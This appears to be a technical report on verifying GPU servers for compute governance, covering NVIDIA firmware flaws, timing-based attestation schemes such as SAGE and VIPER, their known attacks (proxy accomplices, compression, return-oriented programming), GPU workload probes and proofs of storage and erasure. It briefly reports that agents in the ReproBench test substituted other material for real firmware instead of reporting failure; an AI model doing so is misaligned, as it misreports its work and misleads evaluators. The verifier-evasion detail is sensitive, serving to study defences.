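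The vulnerabilities affect the GPU's VBIOS and a separate management controller on NVIDIA's multi-GPU boards. An alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council covers two flaws in Hopper systems that NVIDIA disclosed in March 2025. *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a third flaw. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* lists both Hopper and Blackwell systems as affected by it. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* covers a fourth flaw. CVE numbers come from the public catalogue of software and hardware flaws.

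| Flaw | Where it is | What the attacker needs | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0114 | Management controller, Hopper eight-GPU boards | Administrator access to the BMC | Code execution, data tampering |
| CVE-2024-0141 | GPU VBIOS, Hopper eight-GPU boards | A tenant's access to the GPU | Denial of service |
| CVE-2025-23301 | VBIOS settings, Hopper and Blackwell systems | Local access with low privileges | Denial of service |
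| CVE-2025-23337 | Management controller, GB200, GB300 and B300 systems | Administrator access to the BMC | Code execution, data tampering |

None of these descriptions mentions replacing the GPU's own firmware. The management-controller flaws look more useful for deception. That controller manages the GPU board for the rest of the server, so an operator who ran their own code on it could probably falsify the information the BMC receives about the GPUs. Flaws that require administrator access tend to get lower severity ratings, because an outside attacker would have to obtain that access first. But an operator already has it, and also decides whether to install the fix.

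There is no sign that anyone has exploited these flaws. Exploit Intel reproduces an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation of CVE-2025-23301. heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities*, which covers another batch of flaws in NVIDIA's AI and network products, also reported no known ongoing attacks. New flaws keep appearing in related products. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) covers July 2026 fixes for network products. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes a system-firmware flaw in the DGX Spark, a desktop machine, that may allow code execution.

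The closest laboratory demonstration is *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which attacks Arm's Mali GPUs through their controller. Some designs for protecting GPU data secure only the parts that seem critical, which keeps the amount of trusted code small. These designs had left out the controller, and *MOLE* showed that it could undermine the rest. *FAARM* explains that the attacker loads the malicious firmware while the GPU is starting, through a path that the protection doesn't cover. The result doesn't carry over directly to NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, because an attacker would also have to get past the signature checks on their firmware.

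The attack in *GPUBreach* (2026) started on the GPU and ended with control of the host computer, without using altered firmware. The researchers used Rowhammer, a technique that causes memory errors by repeatedly accessing nearby cells, to change the tables that control which GPU memory a program can reach. They then exploited a flaw in how NVIDIA's driver handles messages from the GPU's embedded processor. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* reports that the whole attack took under 20 seconds on an RTX A6000, a workstation card. The paper's reviewers noted that the team had demonstrated the full attack on only one GPU. Still, it suggests that a compromised GPU might be able to attack the software that queries it, as well as returning false answers.

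Two other stories could be mistaken for evidence of GPU firmware malware. PC Gamer's *AMD, Nvidia, and Intel GPUs could be capable of hosting malicious code* covers a technique, reportedly sold on a hacking forum, for hiding code in a GPU's memory. This differs from altering firmware because that memory is erased when the power goes off. AleksandarK's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* reports that the LAPSUS$ group stole about 1 TB of data from NVIDIA, including source code for GPU firmware. The theft may help people looking for flaws, but it wasn't an attack on a GPU.

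The lack of known cases of malicious GPU firmware may mean that NVIDIA's signature checks work well, or that such firmware exists and no one has the tools to find it. Amnpardaz said that very few security products could detect malware even in iLO, which researchers had studied for years.

A criminal who breaks into a GPU server usually wants data or computing time, and can get both from the operating system. An operator has little reason to falsify a GPU's reports until a regulator relies on them. The record so far is therefore a poor guide to what operators would do under an export rule or a treaty, because almost nobody has yet had the motive that compute governance would create.

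### Can AI systems find firmware flaws?

Kamluk said in 2015 that it takes years to master writing drive firmware. AI systems could make this expertise much easier to obtain, and several primary sources from 2026 describe tests of AI systems on parts of this work.

The most direct measurement is Binarly's *Can AI Hack Firmware?* (2026), which tests how well language models find vulnerabilities in UEFI, the standard system firmware in PCs and servers. *ReproBench* (2026) tests a related skill by giving an AI agent only the catalogue number of a known flaw in an internet-connected device. The agent must obtain the firmware, run it in an emulator and produce evidence that the flaw is real. When emulation became difficult, agents tended to substitute something else for the real firmware instead of reporting failure. An evaluator who relied on the agents' own accounts would therefore overestimate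 their ability.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes using agents to look for vulnerabilities in real firmware from embedded devices. The findings are still going through coordinated disclosure. Agents that were simply asked to point out vulnerabilities made guesses that were often wrong. They did better when they could compare the firmware with the open-source projects it was built from, and when people set requirements for confirming each finding.

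*Mjolnir* (2026) is closer to attestation, because its agents look for unknown flaws in root-of-trust firmware and in the hardware designs beneath it. They confirm a flaw with a test they write and run in the project's own simulated environment, so a confirmed flaw may still be hard to exploit on a finished chip.

These tests cover PC and server system firmware, connected devices, embedded products and root-of-trust projects. The closed, signed firmware of a data-centre GPU is a harder target because an outsider usually has neither the source code nor a working emulator. A chip maker has both, so it could use AI agents to find and fix flaws before an operator finds them. The operator could still run the older version while reporting the new one.

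## Can response time prove that a device is running the expected code?

Self-reports are unreliable because altered firmware can return the same answers as approved firmware. Timing-based attestation therefore adds a deadline that altered code should miss. This method could in principle work on older GPUs that have no secret key in the chip.

### A program that checks itself

Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues developed the idea in 2004 with SWATT, a scheme for small embedded devices. The verifier sends a fresh challenge, which the device uses to read its own memory in an unpredictable order and compute a checksum, a short number that depends on every value read. Malware that occupies part of the memory has to keep a copy of the original contents elsewhere and check whether to redirect each read, which takes time. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) notes that SWATT checks the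 device's entire memory, which takes far too long on large systems.

Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer*, avoided this problem in 2005 by checking only a small "verification function", which then vouches for a larger program. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The verifier notes the time and sends a nonce.
2. The verification function computes a checksum over its own instructions, starting from the nonce, and returns it.
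3. The verifier rejects the device if the checksum is wrong or late.
4. Otherwise, the function hashes the program that the verifier cares about, sends the hash and starts the program.

An obvious way to forge the checksum is to run altered checksum code that reads a clean copy of the original. Pioneer makes the checksum depend on the addresses that the code runs from and reads from, so the forger has to fake those values on every pass through the loop. The calculation also alternates addition and exclusive-or. Because the order of these operations affects the result, a forger can't rearrange the steps or split them among several processors.

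Random reading can miss a location, so the loop has to run long enough to make a miss unlikely. If the function occupies n words of memory, the chance that any word remains unread after c × n × ln n random reads is at most n^(1−c). For 1,000 words and c = 2, about 13,800 reads reduce that chance to at most one in a thousand.

Seshadri and colleagues could not prove that their checksum code was the fastest possible, and they called such a proof an open problem. A forger who finds a faster way to compute the same result can use the time saved to hide changes.

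### Ten cycles or eleven

Suppose the genuine loop takes 10 clock cycles per pass and the forger's best version takes 11, because it needs an extra step to redirect a read. On a 1 GHz processor a cycle lasts 1 nanosecond (ns), so the forger loses 1 ns per pass. A verifier would not notice a delay of 1 ns, but the total delay grows with every pass.

Whether the total is noticeable depends on how much response times vary for other reasons. Suppose they vary by about 1 microsecond (µs) when the verifier is connected to the same machine's internal bus, and by about 1 millisecond (ms) when it is connected over a network.

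| Loops | Genuine time | Forged time | Delay | On the local bus | Across the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 µs | 11 µs | 1 µs | Lost in the noise | Lost in the noise |
| 100,000 | 1 ms | 1.1 ms | 0.1 ms | Clear | Lost in the noise |
| 10 million | 100 ms | 110 ms | 10 ms | Clear | Clear |

A distant verifier can make up for a noisy network by asking for more loops, because the forger's delay grows with every loop while the noise from one message and its reply stays about the same.

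The calculation fails if the processor runs faster than the verifier expects. At 1.1 GHz, the forger's 11-cycle loop takes exactly 10 ns, so the delay disappears. Seshadri and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the processor model, clock speed and memory latency, and that nobody has overclocked the processor.

### SAGE on an A100

SAGE applies the idea to the A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU from the Ampere generation, which preceded the H100. A GPU runs many thousands of threads at once, and a forger could use any idle part of the chip to do extra work without causing a delay, so the verifier's code has to keep the whole chip busy. NVIDIA publishes little about the A100's native instructions, so Ivanov and colleagues decoded the instruction format from existing programs and wrote their own code generator. Their code ran about 230% faster than the same checksum produced with NVIDIA's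 assembler. If they had used the slower version, a forger could have written the faster one and used the time saved to do extra work.

SAGE's verifier is a small program on the same server's CPU. It runs in an enclave created by Intel SGX, a processor feature that isolates a program from the operating system. An outside party attests the enclave before trusting it. SAGE is therefore software-based only for the GPU, and it inherits any weakness in SGX.

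The enclave loads the verification function into a 524,288-byte buffer on the GPU. The checksum code sits at the start of the buffer, and pseudo-random values fill the rest. The enclave then records the time and sends one challenge for each of the A100's 108 multiprocessors, the units that execute code.

Each multiprocessor runs two blocks of 1,024 threads, and each thread gets 32 registers, the fastest storage on the chip. This uses all 65,536 of the multiprocessor's registers. A forger who needs another register has to move a value into slower memory, which takes about 30 cycles to access instead of 4.

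Every thread then repeats a loop in which the current checksum determines which part of the buffer to read next, so a forger can't predict which reads will hit altered code. Each read takes 250 to 500 cycles, and the thread fills the wait with shifts and additions that also affect the checksum.

The loop also rewrites one of its own instructions on each pass. That instruction shifts the checksum by a number of places derived from the checksum itself. SAGE does this to defend against a forger who runs altered code while checksumming a clean copy. The forger would have to keep changing the instruction in both copies, which would take extra time on every pass.

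When the loops finish, the GPU adds up the threads' results, first in groups of 32, then within each block and finally across the whole chip, and returns a single number. The enclave computes the same number independently and checks both the value the GPU returned and the time it took to arrive.

A correct answer is evidence about the GPU only at that moment, so SAGE uses it to set up a secure channel. The enclave starts a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key over a public connection, and sends a hash of its half as the challenge. The GPU combines the checksum with a random number and sends back a hash of the result, plus an authentication code that uses the checksum as its key. Only a GPU that ran the genuine code should have the checksum before the deadline. The two sides then reveal the values they hashed and finish the exchange.

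Ivanov and colleagues verified this protocol with Tamarin, a program that checks proofs about security protocols. They assumed that the checksum stays secret for that short time, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who beats the timing test. Once both sides have the key, the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with it. The verification function launches the user's program itself, so no other program can take over in between.

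### How wide is the margin?

Ivanov and colleagues measured four versions of the checksum. The last column gives the time a CPU needed to compute the expected answer on an AMD server and an Intel server.

| Version | Time on the GPU | Share of peak performance | CPU time, AMD / Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without self-modifying code | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| The same, plus one useless instruction | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s / 102 s |
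| With self-modifying code | 0.1309 s | 75% | 10 s / 47 s |
| With self-modifying code and an inner loop | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s / 2,337 s |

The running time of the version without self-modifying code had a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds over 100 runs. The deadline was 0.4964 seconds, 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The tampered code had one extra instruction that does nothing, and its minimum reported time over 100 runs was 0.4966 seconds. Its fastest run therefore missed the deadline by 0.2 ms, or 0.04% of the running time.

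The test can detect one extra instruction in a loop of 428, but the margin is thin. Even if none of 100 tampered runs met the deadline, tampered code could still meet it up to about 3% of the time. Ivanov and colleagues expect an untampered GPU to fail about 0.5% of the time, and the verifier restarts the test when this happens. With 1,024 GPUs, that is about five false alarms per round, so the verifier cannot treat every failure as cheating. But it has to limit restarts, because an operator with a 3% chance per attempt would otherwise pass eventually.

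More seriously, this margin comes from the version without self-modifying code, which lacks SAGE's defence against an attacker running altered code beside a clean copy. The full design needs a much larger loop, of 8,342 instructions, to push old code out of the instruction cache, because the A100 has no instruction for clearing it. The chip then spends a quarter of its capacity waiting for instructions.

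A forger might be able to use some of that idle capacity, although the forger's own instructions would also have to be loaded. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that the large loop reduces the delay an inserted instruction causes, and they don't report a tampering test on this version. Adding an inner loop brings the GPU back to full use, but the Intel server then needs 39 minutes to compute the expected answer, which they consider impractical. They think NVIDIA could fix this with little or no change to the hardware. **The published measurements therefore support SAGE's timing method better than they support the complete defence.**

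The test also reads the buffer at random, so it may miss a change. Ivanov and colleagues calculate that after 2.5 million reads from a buffer of 524,288 words, any given word has a 0.85% chance of remaining unread. That is acceptable for most attacks, since a change to just three words has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being missed. A verifier worried about a one-word change could repeat the test with a new challenge.

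SAGE added less than 5% to the running time of programs that took more than 14.24 ms, and copying data to the GPU took about 2.2 ms longer per gigabyte. These figures leave out encryption, which would add more time. An Intel server with eight A100s would need almost 14 minutes to compute the expected answers for all eight GPUs, one after another, although a verifier that chooses its challenges in advance could presumably do this before the test.

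### What SAGE takes on trust

In the 2023 paper, Ivanov and colleagues assume a remote attacker who has administrator rights and can change any software on the host. The verifier has to trust the hardware and firmware of both the CPU and the GPU. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, allowed the attacker physical access to the server, but not attacks on the GPU chip itself. However, it trusted the GPU driver and the runtime, the library through which programs use the GPU.

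The later version drops the driver and runtime from the list but still partly depends on them. To protect data on the GPU, it relies on a guarantee from CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, that the host's ordinary GPU functions cannot reach memory that a GPU program allocated for itself. This guarantee may not hold if the operator rewrites the driver. Ivanov and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't use undocumented GPU features, and consider it the manufacturer's job to rule out such attacks.

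The verifier must also know the exact GPU model, the number of cores, the memory architecture and the clock speed. The 2023 paper considers this practical when the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware. In compute governance, the operator under suspicion manages it. **A verifier can't use SAGE to discover which GPUs a server contains, because it needs that information to set the deadline.**

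If the GPU's firmware is hostile, passing the test proves very little. The firmware runs on its own small processors, and the checksum doesn't cover it. Hostile firmware could probably raise the clock speed during the test to hide the time taken by extra instructions. It could also let the genuine code pass, then read the new key or change the user's program in memory, and it could still falsify serial numbers and utilisation figures.

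SAGE suits a customer who trusts the cloud provider's equipment but worries that an intruder has taken over the software. It was not built to check the provider. If the example cluster's GPUs are H100s, there is a further obstacle, because SAGE's code is tuned for the A100. Ivanov and colleagues expect it to work on the older Volta and Turing generations with small changes, but make no such prediction for Hopper, the H100's generation.

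### Can a forger beat the checksum?

*On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) presented attacks on the leading schemes of the time, including SWATT. Its techniques included code compression and return-oriented programming. With compression, malware makes room for itself by compressing the genuine program, then decompresses the parts that the checksum reads. With return-oriented programming, an attacker controls the device by stringing together fragments of legitimate code already in memory, which leaves few or no foreign instructions for a checksum to detect.

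Random filler makes the compression attack harder, because random data doesn't compress. SAGE's buffer includes this filler, but the buffer takes up only about 0.001% of the A100's 40 GB of memory. For the rest of the memory, SAGE depends on keeping the whole chip so busy that no other code can run without slowing the checksum.

Pioneer drew objections in the month it was published. Seshadri and colleagues had considered an attacker who runs the checksum inside a virtual machine controlled by a hidden layer of software. The checksum reads the processor's status flags on every pass, and they expected each read to delay the hidden layer. The blog post *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005) called their assumptions about such software unfounded and argued that VMware's existing product showed that the scheme was vulnerable.

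*Conqueror* (Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi) also lists attackers who control this hidden layer as a gap in Pioneer. It adds that researchers had found other ways around Pioneer, such as desynchronising the separate tables a processor uses to find code and data in memory. An attacker who makes the two tables disagree can have the processor run altered code at an address where the checksum reads the original. Because the processor itself does the redirecting, the attacker may not need the extra instruction that the timing test is meant to detect.

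These attacks use processor features that the designers had not fully accounted for, and newer chips have more features. *Verifying the System State for the Absence of Malware on Commodity Platforms*, a 2015 thesis, says that existing software-based techniques do not cover the new hardware features of embedded platforms. Work on simple devices has continued with schemes such as Surminski's RealSWATT, which is for embedded devices that must respond within strict time limits. A data-centre GPU is far more complex than these devices, and much of its design is secret. Outside researchers have to guess which features might help a forger, while the manufacturer, or anyone who has stolen its documents, may already know.

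El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues (2012) objected more generally that earlier software-based techniques lacked concrete security guarantees. Designers had tested their schemes against known attacks but hadn't ruled out better ones. Gligor and Woo tried to provide a proof in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (2019). Their checksum evaluates a polynomial by Horner's rule, which needs one multiplication and one addition per degree. In general, no method needs fewer, so a forger can't reduce the number of operations by rearranging the arithmetic.

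But the proof applies to an idealised computer on which every instruction takes one unit of time. On an A100, reading from main memory can take more than a hundred times as long as reading a register. Ivanov and colleagues also pointed out in 2022 that large memories require very large polynomials, which take minutes to compute. In 2023 they described adapting the method to GPUs as future work. The proof is therefore "unconditional" only for the idealised computer, and a verifier would still have to show that a real GPU matches it closely enough.

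### The accomplice in the next rack

Even a perfect checksum doesn't show which device computed it. In a proxy attack, the tested device forwards the challenge to a second machine, which runs the genuine code and sends back the right answer.

In the earlier example, a distant verifier needed 10 million loops to detect the forgery's delay over the network noise. It might set the deadline at 105 ms, halfway between the genuine time and the forged one. An accomplice with the same processor finishes in 100 ms, which leaves 5 ms to exchange messages within the building. A processor that is 20% faster finishes in about 83 ms and leaves about 22 ms. The operator can therefore use the accomplice to meet the deadline without writing an 11-cycle forgery.

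Seshadri and colleagues assumed that the device could not communicate with any other machine during the test. They suggested connecting it to the verifier with a cable, or configuring the network switches so that its messages could reach only the verifier. An on-site inspector could connect the cable, but a remote verifier would have to rely on the operator's switches.

*VIPER* (Li, McCune and Perrig, 2011) offers a better answer for peripherals, such as network cards and disk controllers. It is the version of timing-based attestation closest to the firmware problem, because it checks the peripheral's own firmware. The verifier is a program on the host CPU that checks the fastest peripherals first. Each peripheral keeps running the verification function after it passes, so it can't help a slower one cheat.

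This leaves accomplices outside the machine. Li and colleagues make the conservative assumption that the accomplice computes the answer in no time at all. The extra delay from cheating is then:

time to send the challenge on + time to get the answer back − time the device needs to compute it honestly

The verifier can detect the attack only if an honest device's calculation takes clearly less time than a round trip to the accomplice. For a gigabit Ethernet link, Li and colleagues calculate a minimum round trip of 1,152 ns, the time needed to transmit the smallest possible message in each direction. One calculation that short can't cover all the code, so VIPER uses a long series of them.

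VIPER also increases the amount of data that the accomplice has to return. The prototype's network card kept 26 running checksum values, and the verifier asked for only one of them each time. The next challenge determined which one, and it arrived just before the answer was due, so the accomplice had to send every value that might be needed. If the card picked one of the 26 at random, its chance of being right ten times in a row would be about one in 140 trillion.

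The prototype ran on a Netgear card with two 200 MHz processors. The verifier tested one processor, then kept it busy while testing the other. Li and colleagues considered only attacks over a network and excluded attackers who could change the hardware. They also assumed that the host's operating system was trustworthy during the test, which they called "a strong assumption". If the operator is the adversary, the adversary controls that operating system. Another objection, from Zaddach and colleagues, is that drives' delays are hard to predict.

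SAGE is more vulnerable to accomplices than VIPER is. Its deadline was 2.3 ms later than the average honest answer, and a message can cross a data centre and return in a small fraction of a millisecond. So at the tested settings, an identical A100 in another server could probably answer in time. Ivanov and colleagues reply that the verifier can reduce the number of loops until the network delay becomes noticeable.

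This works against an equally fast accomplice, but a faster one is more difficult. Suppose that the operator has a GPU that computes the checksum 20% faster and that messages take 20 µs to go there and back. The genuine test would have to finish within 120 µs, or the accomplice would save more time on the calculation than it lost on the network. SAGE's 100,000 loops took 0.4941 seconds, about 4.9 µs each, so only 24 would fit. The extra instruction in the tampering test cost about 36 ns per loop, which adds up to less than 1 µs over 24 loops. The verifier would have to detect that delay through a connection to the GPU that itself takes about half a microsecond each way. **A test short enough to expose the accomplice may be too short to expose the forger.**

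Timing tests over a network are more promising when nobody has a reason to supply an accomplice. According to Ivanov and colleagues, *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* (Kovah et al., 2012) extended the method to Windows computers, so that a remote verifier could check running machines in a corporate environment. A company that checks its own laptops for malware controls the network and wants an honest result, but a data-centre operator under an export rule or a treaty may control the network and have a reason to falsify the result.

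SAGE tests GPUs in the same server the way VIPER tests peripherals, starting with the most powerful and keeping each one occupied while it tests the rest. A verifier could also challenge all 1,024 GPUs in the cluster at the same moment, so that no declared GPU would be free to help another. An undeclared GPU could still help, so the test assumes that there is no hidden hardware, which is one of the claims the verifier wanted to check. But an undeclared GPU of the same speed can stand in for only about one GPU at a time, so an operator that had sold 200 of its GPUs would need about 200 others to pass.

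## What can performance tests show about GPUs, memory, storage and links?

A verifier can check how much memory a machine has by setting it a task that needs the claimed amount. Altered firmware can report a false figure, but it can't fit 60 GB of random data into 10 GB of memory. A performance test only checks for a resource, so any code can produce the answer, provided the answer is correct and on time. Self-checking code such as SAGE, by contrast, uses timing to establish which program is running.

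Tests of this kind could be useful for H100s, which give Fleet Intelligence no signed evidence. The tests don't require a secret key in the chip or uncompromised firmware. But an accomplice can defeat them by supplying the answer, as it can with SAGE.

### Three puzzles that keep a GPU busy

Monfared and colleagues designed four probes for cases where neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted. In each probe, the verifier sends a random challenge, checks the answer and records how long it took. A GPU that is secretly doing other work should answer late. They tested the probes on the H100 and the T4, a much smaller and older NVIDIA card with about 15 GB of usable memory.

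In the hash puzzle, the GPU has to find an input whose hash falls below a target, which it can only do by guessing. If each guess succeeds with probability p, the GPU needs 1/p guesses on average, while the verifier can check the answer with one hash. The puzzle uses Argon2, a hash function designed to need a lot of memory (1 MB per thread here), which makes it harder to hand the work to a specialised chip.

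The solving times for 1,000 solutions on the T4 followed an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation is as large as the average, so one slow answer is weak evidence that the GPU is doing other work. The verifier therefore has to add up several solving times and compare the total with a limit. Suppose an idle GPU takes 1 second per puzzle on average, and the verifier uses 20 puzzles, roughly the minimum that Monfared and colleagues recommend. If the verifier accepts a 5% rate of false alarms, the limit is 27.9 seconds. A GPU that gives half its capacity to another job needs 40 seconds on average, but it will still finish within the limit about 7% of the time. With 50 puzzles and the same false alarm rate, this falls to about 0.1%.

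The sequential delay function's run time varies much less. The GPU squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up a single chain. Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can compute the result faster, so the prover must not have them. The GPU also returns a short proof that lets the verifier confirm the result without repeating the squarings. On the T4, 256 parallel chains of about a million squarings took 5.216 seconds on average over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds.

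The matrix puzzle targets the tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in large AI models. The GPU multiplies pairs of pseudo-random matrices until the hash of a product falls below a target. To check that a product C equals A times B, the verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product passes each round at most half the time. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, so a wrong product passes all of them at most once in 32 times. For matrices with 32,768 rows, five rounds need about 2,000 times less arithmetic than computing the product. However, the prover has to send the product, which is more than 4 GB at four bytes per entry. The verifier also has to tolerate small differences, because GPUs round their results.

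The researchers then ran ordinary language models on the same GPU while it solved the puzzles. In their charts of the hash puzzle's times, based on 300 solutions per condition, the 9 GB model caused a longer delay than the 2 GB one. For the other two puzzles, they also gave averages.

| Model running on the same GPU | Memory it used | Delay function on the T4 | Matrix puzzle on the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
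| None | 0 GB | 5.134 s | 2.258 s |
| TinyLlama-1.1 | 2 GB | 6.865 s | 2.995 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 GB | 9.250 s | 3.802 s |
| Llama-2 (16-bit) | 12 GB | 6.041 s | Not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48 GB | Not reported | 4.685 s |

Even TinyLlama slowed the delay function by about a third, nearly 100 times the standard deviation of the idle runs. Llama-2 used six times as much memory but slowed it less. Monfared and colleagues explain that the models rely on different parts of the chip, and the delay function competes only for the general-purpose cores. The delay is therefore a poor guide to the size of the hidden model. An operator could presumably choose software that leaves the tested units mostly free, so a verifier would need more than one probe.

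The idle times also need careful calibration. The matrix puzzle took an average of 1.321 seconds in one experiment and 2.258 seconds in another, although both had the same stated difficulty and matrix size and apparently neither had a model running. A verifier who set the time limit from the first experiment would have failed honest GPUs in the second.

A bigger problem is that a late answer shows that the GPU was busy, but not with what. A customer's permitted chatbot and an undeclared training run can cause the same delay. If the verifier sends puzzles only occasionally, the operator can pause the hidden job, answer at full speed and resume. Continuous puzzles prevent this, but they take computing time from legitimate work. In ten-minute tests run alongside models of various sizes, all three continuous methods noticeably increased power use, and two of them, the hash puzzle and the delay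 function, also noticeably reduced the models' output.

### Is the data still in the GPU's memory?

The fourth probe is harder to evade by pausing. It tests whether a large block of data has stayed in the GPU's own memory:

1. The verifier fills part of the GPU's memory with random data, 60 GB in the main experiment.
2. After a random wait of up to two minutes, it sends fresh nonces.
3. The GPU hashes the nonces together with the stored data. Each result determines which data it reads next, so it can't fetch the right parts in advance.
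4. The verifier checks the answer and the time.

Suppose an operator moves the 60 GB into the server's main memory to make room for a model. An H100 can read its own memory at about 3.35 TB per second, so reading 60 GB takes about 18 ms. Its link to the rest of the server carries about 64 GB per second, so reading the same data over that link takes about 0.94 seconds. The operator can pause the model when the challenge arrives, but still has to bring the data back over the slower link.

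In 550 measurements on an H100, the gap between the two cases was more than 350 ms. This is well below the 0.92 seconds the simple calculation predicts, possibly because hashing takes time in both cases and the GPU can hash one part while it fetches the next. The gap is still more than ten times the network delay of about 25 ms in a remote version of the test.

The test can detect a model only if the model is too big for the memory that the test data leaves free. The H100 in the experiment had 96 GB of memory, and the test data filled 60 GB, leaving 36 GB. The 48 GB Qwen model didn't fit, so part of the test data spilled into main memory and the answers were visibly slower. The 2 GB and 9 GB models fitted easily. A verifier can fill more of the memory to catch smaller models, but this leaves less for permitted work.

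Monfared and colleagues report negligible effects on power use and output, because the GPU does nothing extra between challenges. But the test data would occupy three quarters of the memory on the common 80 GB version of the H100. That could be acceptable for chips that are supposed to be idle, but hardly for a cluster that serves customers.

Monfared and colleagues present all four probes as indicators of GPU use and say that they are not cryptographic proofs. They set no formal thresholds and did not measure how often the probes would wrongly flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. The models in their experiments were ordinary software that competed with the probes only by accident. The results therefore show that the probes respond to other work on the GPU, but not that they can catch an operator who designs that work to avoid detection.

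### How many blocks does a verifier have to read?

A similar test works for storage. The verifier fills a drive with random data, then asks for blocks at random positions. The data has to be incompressible, or the drive could store it in less space. It also has to be different for every drive, or the operator could use one copy to answer for all 1,024 drives.

Writing 30 TB at 5 GB per second takes 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. Checking the data is much faster because the verifier can read back a random sample. If a fraction f of the data is missing, the chance that k random queries all miss the gap is (1 − f)^k. The verifier needs 44 queries for a 99% chance of detecting that a tenth is missing, and 459 for a hundredth. These numbers don't depend on the drive's size, so 44 random queries across the cluster's declared 30.7 petabytes would have the same 99% chance of detecting that a tenth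 of it didn't exist.

Sending the random data to the drives takes the most time. If the verifier generates the data from a secret key, it can store only the key and recreate any block to check an answer. But it still has to send all the data, and 30.7 petabytes would take about seven days over a single 400-gigabit-per-second connection.

A timing test can't show that a server has a drive if the verifier sends the server a short seed and lets it generate the test data. The operator can generate whichever block the verifier requests instead of storing the data. An ordinary processor can produce a small block in a few microseconds, usually faster than a flash drive can read one, so the operator would pass the test with no drive.

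Proofs of space are designed to solve this problem. The prover fills its storage with values called labels, each a hash that depends on several others. If the verifier asks for a label that is missing, the prover may have to recreate a long chain of labels, which takes too long. The verifier can therefore send a short seed and still have reason to believe the labels are in storage.

Filling a drive also overwrites its contents, so the verifier can run the full test only on an empty drive, before the operator puts it to use. Once the drive holds a customer's files, the verifier can test only the free space.

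### Proving that nothing else is stored

A verifier may want to know that a device holds only what the verifier put there, for example that a GPU no longer holds a particular model. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed a way to show this for small embedded devices. The verifier sends enough random data to fill all of the device's writable memory, and the device sends it back. Because the data can't be compressed and the memory has a fixed size, a device that returns everything had no room for anything else. This erases any malware without the verifier having to find it, and the verifier can then install clean code.

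The proof doesn't depend on how much computing power the adversary has, or on strict timing. It does depend on four other assumptions:

- The verifier knows exactly how much writable memory the device has.
- The adversary cannot change the hardware.
- A small program in read-only memory receives the data and sends it back.
- The device gets no outside help during the test.

Perito and Tsudik contrast their problem with checking that a cloud storage server still has all of a customer's files. The server may hold any amount of other data, but the embedded device has to show that it holds nothing else. It can show this because the verifier already knows the size of its memory. If a device with 100 MB of memory returns 100 MB of random data, it has no room for anything else.

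A data-centre drive doesn't meet this condition well. Solid-state drives usually contain more flash memory than they make available, because the controller needs spare space to replace worn cells. A drive that returns a full 30 TB of random data may still have room for other data in an area that only its firmware can reach. An operator with physical access can also add hardware, and Perito and Tsudik say it would be easy to prove that software attestation is impossible when an attacker can change the hardware.

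The assumption that the prover gets no outside help is also hard to meet. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes a scheme that enforces it by jamming every nearby device except the prover during the test. An operator would be unlikely to accept this for a rack of servers in use, and radio jamming would not stop the servers from getting help over their cables.

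Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues, in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, replaced isolation with a limit on distance. After the device fills its memory, the verifier asks for one random block at a time and times each reply. The time limit is too short for the device to forward the question to a more distant accomplice and relay the answer. They proved the method secure both when the verifier sends all the random data and when it sends only a seed and the device computes labels, much as in a proof of space.

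Existing proofs of space left too much storage uncovered to prove erasure, because malware could hide in the uncovered part. Some uncovered storage is tolerable when a verifier only wants to know whether about 30 TB exists. Bursuc and colleagues note that the security proof of one earlier erasure protocol covered only 1/32 of the device's memory. The security proof of their own protocol covers all but a small proportion, because the device can compute the labels with almost no extra working memory.

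The distance limit suits a small sensor whose accomplice is far away. In a data centre, the accomplice could be in the next rack. A flash drive takes roughly 0.1 ms to read a random block, and the normal variation in that time could hide the time a request takes to reach the next rack and return.

Even a perfect erasure proof applies only to the tested device. The operator can copy a model to another drive before the test and copy it back afterwards, so erasing one GPU's memory is very weak evidence that the model no longer exists anywhere in the building.

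### Testing a link

To test a link, the verifier can place random data on one GPU, have it send the data to a second GPU, and request a hash of what the second GPU received. NVLink on an H100 carries about 450 GB per second in each direction, so 60 GB should arrive in about 0.13 seconds. The same transfer takes 1.2 seconds over a network connection of 400 gigabits per second. A prompt and correct hash is good evidence of a fast path, as long as the second GPU could not have obtained the data earlier.

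An operator can delay a transfer on purpose, so a slow response is poor evidence that the connection itself is slow. A link test therefore can't enforce the proposed rule that keeps groups of 128 chips apart.

Fast links can also undermine the memory test. An operator could move a GPU's 60 GB of test data to a neighbouring GPU instead of main memory, which would cut the retrieval time from 0.94 seconds to about 0.13. The verifier can counter this by filling the memory of all eight GPUs in the server and testing them together.

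### Evidence of a minimum, never a maximum

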